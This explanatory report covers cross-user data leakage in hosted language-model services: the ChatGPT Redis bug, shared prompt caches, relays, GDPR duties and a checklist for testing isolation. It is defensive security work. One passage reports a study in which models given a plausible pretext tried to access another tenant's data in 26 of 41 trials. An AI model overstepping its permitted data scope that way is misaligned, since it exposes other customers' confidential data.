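ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, to avoid checking the main database for every request. They reached Redis through a pool of reusable connections. Each connection had a queue of outgoing requests and a queue of incoming replies, and the software assumed that the next reply always belonged to the latest request. With Alice and Bob as two ChatGPT users, the failure went like this:

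1. Alice's request asks Redis for her data.
2. The server cancels the request before collecting the reply.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Alice's reply still on its way.
4. Bob's request gets that connection and asks for his own data.
5. Bob's request collects the next reply, which contains Alice's data.

Usually the reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error. If the type matched Bob's request, the server accepted the reply as his. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library. It became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when a change to OpenAI's servers caused a surge in canceled requests.

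Besides titles, some users may have seen the first message of another person's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. The bug may also have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiration date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. Some of it went to the wrong people in subscription emails, and some may have appeared on the subscription management page. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had reached someone else.

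OpenAI patched the library, notified affected users and restored all but a few hours of chat history. It also added checks that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. Such checks are useful for any response cache or memory store because they can catch a wrong result whatever its cause. A separate cache key for each user would not have been enough, since Bob's request was for the right data but received the wrong reply.

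### Reports from 2026

On June 5, 2026, users of the Claude API reported receiving answers to other people's prompts. cside's *AI API security* (2026), a blog post from a browser security vendor, collected the reports. Anthropic's status page recorded about three hours of "elevated errors" on five models and did not mention a data leak. According to cside, Anthropic had not confirmed that customers saw one another's data. The post compares the incident to the Redis bug, but only the symptoms are known to be similar, because the cause is not public.

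Output that seems to belong to another user is weak evidence of a leak because models can invent convincing details. In the forum thread *Cross-session content leakage*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported commands and file paths that seemed to come from someone else's computer. Cursor traced the request to one user on one machine, with no other sessions mixed in. Every suspicious path had produced a "not found" error, and Cursor concluded that the model had made them up.

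The user could not verify this. To investigate such a complaint, the contract-review company would need a record of which user, conversation and memory entries went into each prompt.

### A separate machine for each session

Users' data can also mix when agents run code and edit files. If Alice's and Bob's agents run on the same machine, one may find files or running programs left by the other. Some services for running agents, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, prevent this by giving each session its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, memory and disk.

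The separation ends at the edge of the machine:

| Resource | Does a separate virtual machine keep Alice and Bob apart? |
|---|---|
| Files on the machine's own disk | Yes |
| Running programs and their memory | Yes |
| Conversation history or long-term memory in an outside database | Only if the database checks the owner |
| Response cache outside the machine | Only if its keys include the user |
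| Provider account, with its prompt cache and rate limits | No, if all sessions use the same credential |

Bob's upload can therefore still get a cache hit on Alice's contract, even if their agents run on separate machines.

Other services outside the machines can also connect them. In September 2026, TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reported that ChatGPT's containers, a lighter form of isolation, could exchange data between accounts through a shared internal service.

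The application also has to send each user to the right machine. If it lets Bob resume a session using Alice's session ID, he may reach her machine while her files are still on it. The server has to check that the session belongs to him before connecting him, just as it would for a stored conversation.

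## Why developers assume per-user protection, and who has to provide it

When Alice logs in to the contract-review application, she sees only her own firm's documents, history and bill. These boundaries stop where the application sends its request to the provider under a single API key, but developers who have built them can easily assume that they extend to the model.

### Logins, promises and field names

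Relays create the same impression by giving each customer a separate key and bill. Sun and colleagues read the main documentation of the relay programs they tested, which covers authentication, quotas, routing and load balancing. A customer could easily infer that each key gets its own cache, but the documentation contains no explicit promise of this.

Provider documentation promises isolation but usually doesn't mention end users. When OpenAI announced automatic caching in *Prompt Caching in the API* (2024), it wrote that prompt caches "are not shared between organizations". That was accurate for the chat models it covered, but a hurried reader could take it as a promise that Alice and Bob don't share a cache. Developers also got caching without changing any code, so many never had to decide who should share a cache.

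Researchers use the same vocabulary. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, defines the tenant as the developer who builds an application. It describes five trust boundaries, including one between tenants but none specifically between two end users of the same application.

A design can also protect one shared resource so well that the others get little attention. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a Red Hat system for serving many tenants. It focuses on document search, which returned another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes without ownership checks. The system checks ownership before any document enters a prompt, then lets all tenants share the model. The paper states that the design's guarantees exclude timing and cache attacks, but a developer who copies the design and overlooks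 that exclusion could end up with a shared cache.

The word "private" can also mislead. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude with an open model on a company's own shared cluster, where vLLM's prefix cache supplied 86.4% of the prompt tokens. The study counts keeping source code on the company's network as an advantage. That keeps outsiders away, but two departments that keep secrets from each other would still need a boundary inside the cluster.

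Field names add to the confusion. In the forum thread *Is prompt caching compatible with End-user ID's?*, a developer who followed OpenAI's safety advice by sending an end-user ID with every call wondered whether the IDs were the reason for so few cache hits. The reply quoted OpenAI's guide of the time and said the IDs should increase hits. Mistral suggests using a conversation, session or workflow ID as its prompt cache key, which could look like a boundary around each conversation.

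A correct answer can leave a developer with the wrong impression. In the thread *Gemini API Implicit Caching Behavior*, a developer asked whether User B's answer could contain text that appeared only in User A's prompt. The reply was no, because the cache reuses work only for exactly matching tokens. The developer considered the matter resolved, but nobody had mentioned that User B could learn from a cache hit that someone had already sent the same text.

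### Tests that find nothing

A careful developer might upload a document as one test user, upload it again as another, and look for cached tokens. A count of zero has several possible explanations besides isolation:

- The prompt was too short to cache.
- The application uses the Claude API and never asked for caching.
- The two users put different questions in the same message as the document, which prevents a match on recent OpenAI models.
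- The second request reached a different machine or, through a relay, a different provider account.

The four-request test shows whether an entry formed, but it can still miss sharing by chance because of routing. Sun and colleagues observed a sharing rate of one in eight on one relay. If that were the true rate, five tests in a row would all miss the sharing 51% of the time, and 20 tests would all miss it 7% of the time.

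### How many developers believe it?

No one appears to have surveyed developers about which boundary protects their end users. The closest study is *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), which examines developers' discussions of AI coding environments. Its researchers used a language model to select 3,801 candidate posts, then reviewed them by hand and kept 446. They identified 32 kinds of security and privacy problems. Because the study covers problems that developers report, it would miss a belief that nobody has questioned.

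The forum threads are weak evidence that developers assume per-user protection. The developer in *Caching in LLM Apps*, whose whole application used one API key, suspected that users might share a cache and asked how to prevent it. The Gemini developer was also unsure. The clearest sign of the assumption is in *Prompt caching - how many prompts are cached?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A developer there asked how many prefixes OpenAI caches per organization and "how many per user", taking for granted that each user has a separate share. Another developer replied that the `user` field does not separate caches. People who ask such questions are also unlikely to be typical, since those who are confident in the wrong answer have no reason to ask.

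Relay defaults, which ignore the customer's identity when choosing a credential, are better evidence of what happens in practice. But they could reflect a preference for simple load balancing, a decision to accept the risk, or no thought about caches. The evidence supports the claim that many systems run as if someone else separated their users, but it does not show how many developers believe that someone else does.

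### One party knows the users, another controls the cache

Only the application, or the relay for its own customers, can tell which requests belong to which person, and only the operator of the inference engine controls which stored work a request can reuse. To separate Alice from Bob and still let each reuse their own work, the application or relay has to pass an identifier and the operator has to use it to enforce the separation.

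Sun and Xiao conclude in *Where the Savings Go* that "providers that need isolation should salt per trust domain." They recommend that providers accept an isolation key from whichever layer can identify the boundary, and that the engine use this key as a salt.

An application or a provider can each provide some protection without the other's help, but this adds overhead. The application can put markers in its prompts or turn caching off, and the provider can isolate every request. They need to cooperate only to get protection with less overhead, which is what most applications want.

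Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses against all kinds of attacks on hosted models and found that customers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's help. The other 30 need the provider, including both defenses for the inference engine's stored states. Of those two, only SafeKV protects against other customers who watch response times. The count covers published research, so it omits simple measures such as setting a salt field, which also works only if the engine's operator supports it. A company that runs its own engine is both customer and provider, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to add these protections.

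When responsibility is divided between a provider and a gateway such as OpenRouter, each can reasonably defend its own conduct. Fahey calls this a "shared responsibility gap". The provider keeps organizations apart and assumes that everyone using one organization's credentials trusts each other. The gateway forwards requests and may not know how the provider's cache works. Fahey points out that neither may notice the problem unless it tests for it.

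### Should the provider require a key?

A provider can change a default for all its customers at once, including those who never read the guide. For example, the inference provider Tinfoil's software libraries generate a cache secret automatically, but this is enough only for an application with a single user. Tinfoil tells developers of multi-user applications to send a stable, distinct value for each user or group, because otherwise all requests under one API identity share a cache. Programs that call the API without the libraries get no automatic secret.

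The default stops there because Tinfoil can't tell one application's users apart. A provider could reject every request without a user key, but this would break existing applications, and a developer in a hurry could send the same key, such as "default", for everyone. The provider couldn't distinguish that from one user sending many requests, and it couldn't detect a forged key either.

Another safe default is to cache nothing unless the application requests it, as on the Claude API. A developer who never reads the guide then has no shared cache to worry about, but may pay far more. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* reports that one developer's agent read 99.3% of its input tokens from Anthropic's cache, at a tenth of the normal price. Without caching, the input would have cost about nine times as much. Claude Code sets its own cache points, so its users get these savings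 without choosing to cache.

Separating users also reduces the provider's capacity. According to Zhou and colleagues, SafeKV achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of a separate cache for each user. It does this by sharing text between users when a detector judges it harmless, so a detector that misses private text exposes it.

Providers can reasonably do only a limited amount by default, but most could do more than they do now. They could offer a key documented as a security boundary and warn customers whose requests lack one. Sun and Xiao add that a provider that lets separate trust domains share should make sharing an explicit option and state what it leaks.

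### Should the application carry the duty?

The application's developer manages user logins and chose to serve many people through one account. The developer can already separate users by giving them different workspaces or keys, where the provider supports them. The extra cost is small when users send long contracts and larger when they send short messages that follow long instructions.

Forgery is manageable if the server takes the user's identity from the login. Agents need extra care, because a model may fill in the fields of a request. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that let a model name a tenant and then check whether the caller may access that tenant's data. When the researchers supplied a plausible pretext, the models tried to go outside the intended tenant in 26 of 41 trials, and the check let all 26 attempts through. The researchers recommend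 removing the tenant field from the tool and taking the scope from a verified credential. Their tests covered data access, but a cache key that a model can choose would have the same weakness.

The weakness of this position is that a developer may never read the guide. If the developer forgets the key, nothing breaks and the company's bill goes down, but Alice's firm bears a risk it probably can't notice. Making the application responsible works only if somebody tells its developer in a place they can't miss, such as a contract, a required field or a failed security review.

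### What a relay owes its customers

A relay that pools customers has the clearest duty to isolate them, because its choice of credentials puts unrelated companies in one cache. It can also tell them apart by their keys. Its customers have no control over which credential the relay uses, even if they read every guide the provider publishes.

Separate provider accounts are scarce, so a relay that insists on separation must sometimes refuse a request. Sun and colleagues simulated 50,000 request histories with failures, retries and partial answers. Under their strict policy, the relay refused to continue in 8,389 of them, about a sixth. The researchers added the failures deliberately, so a real relay would refuse far less often, but customers who buy from a relay partly for reliability would notice the refusals.

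To stop customers from forging each other's keys, a relay should override the values they send. Doing this carelessly creates a new problem. If the relay replaces the contract-review company's keys with a single key for that company, it keeps other relay customers out but puts Alice and Bob back together. It can avoid this by using both identities:

key sent to the provider = HMAC(relay's secret; relay customer, end-user key from that customer)

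Another relay customer who copies Alice's end-user key gets a different result, because the first part differs. If a customer sends no end-user key, the relay can still separate that customer from other customers. A second relay in the chain would have to include this key when it derives its own.

The three positions are therefore compatible. Whoever puts several people behind one credential should pass on information that distinguishes them, and whoever runs the cache should use it to keep them separate. A relay has the weakest excuse for doing neither, because its customers can fix the omission only by bringing their own credentials.

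### Contracts and data-protection law

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues reviewed provider terms, which deal with who may sell access. OpenAI's services agreement prohibits customers from reselling or sharing accounts and from selling or transferring API keys. It allows them to build products on the API for their own end users, so the contract-review company's arrangement is ordinary. Individual enterprise agreements can differ.

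Sun and colleagues conclude that a relay ordinarily complies with providers' terms if it buys API capacity and resells inference, but not if it redistributes consumer subscriptions. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict reselling its services without express approval, so reselling inference from its models seems to comply only if the relay has that approval. A relay's customer would do well to ask whether it does. Even a relay with permission to resell may pool its customers' caches.

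Alice's firm normally has no contract with the provider, so its claim is against the contract-review company, under whatever confidentiality terms the two agreed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the contract application, the roles would usually run like this:

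| Party | Likely role for personal data in Alice's contract |
|---|---|
| Alice's firm | Controller |
| Contract-review company | Processor |
| Relay, if there is one | Processor engaged by the contract-review company |
| Model provider | Processor engaged by the company or the relay |

The roles depend on the facts, whatever the contract says. A company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers would usually be a controller itself.

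Under Article 28, a processor needs the controller's authorization to engage another processor and must impose the same data-protection obligations on it by contract. If the second processor fails to meet them, the first remains fully liable to the controller. Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The contract-review company therefore can't escape its duty by blaming the provider's cache, so it has a reason to demand an enforceable key and to use one that already exists.

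The GDPR has no specific rule on prompt caches, and it protects only information about identifiable people. It may not cover a price agreed between two companies, although most contracts also name individuals. If Bob used a cache hit to confirm that someone had submitted a document about a particular patient, the case for calling it an unauthorized disclosure would be much stronger than if the document were a standard supply agreement. It is uncertain how a regulator would treat either one.

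Other rules add little on this point. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, not including the GDPR. They rated the EU AI Act as only partly covering the confidentiality of users' data, because the relevant security duties apply only to high-risk systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Who can separate end users at each layer

Who has to provide per-user protection depends on what Alice and Bob share. The table covers applications that buy inference from a provider, directly or through a relay.

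| Layer | Who knows the boundary between end users | Who can enforce it | Who does so today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | The application | The provider, using a key from the application | Fireworks, W&B and Tinfoil document keys for this; OpenAI's key separates at least the accounting; most other providers separate only accounts |
| Queue and batch | The application | The provider | Nobody by default in the engines researchers have examined |
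| Context | The application | The application and its memory or database services | Applications that check ownership on every read |
| Quota | The application | The application for each person, the provider for accounts and their subdivisions | Providers for accounts; applications that count each user's requests |
| Credentials | The application for end users, the relay for its customers | Whoever chooses the credential for a request | Relays whose operators bind customers to separate accounts, and customers who bring their own keys |

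### Choosing a unit and testing it

An application can settle most of these questions with two test users and a few hours of work.

1. **Choose the unit.** Ask who may learn that a particular document has passed through the system. If everyone at a law firm may, use the firm. If two teams there act for competing clients, use the client's matter. A person who writes all of their own requests rarely needs anything smaller.

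2. **List every path to a model.** Include each provider, model, region and relay, as well as background jobs, staging systems and the fallback used during an outage. A key that works on one path may disappear on another.

3. **Set the identifier on the server.** Take it from the login and carry it through every path. If a request arrives without one, refuse it or send it without caching.

4. **Run the four-request test on each path.** Put the two test users in different units, and use the application's real prompt layout with a long random text. Use a new text for each test, because each test leaves entries behind and some services, including OpenAI, offer no way to clear the cache. Subtract any cached tokens that belong to shared instructions.

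5. **Check that sharing still works where it should.** Repeat the test with two users in the same unit. If they can't share either, the first result may only mean that the requests reached different machines.

6. **Repeat it enough times.** With no hits in 20 valid tests, the true rate could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 5% takes 72 tests. A pool of credentials needs more tests than a single one, or a log that shows which credential each request used.

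7. **Try to forge the key.** Log in as Bob and send the identifier of Alice's firm from the browser, then through any agent that can set request fields. The server should ignore it.

8. **Break something.** Let Alice's request succeed, then make Bob's usual credential return errors and send his request. Do the same with a timeout and with an unavailable model. Bob may get an error or a separate route, but he should never get a hit on Alice's text.

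9. **Compare the outgoing requests and response times.** Log the credential and cache key on the last request before the provider, with secrets hidden. Measure the time to first token too, because a provider can report a miss even if it reused the stored work. If the times suggest reuse, ask the provider in writing what its key separates.

10. **Run the tests again after every change of relay, model or provider.** Between tests, an operator can use a method that Sun and colleagues suggest and put a unique random passage in its own protected instructions. A cache hit on that passage from an account that should not share the cache means that a boundary has failed.
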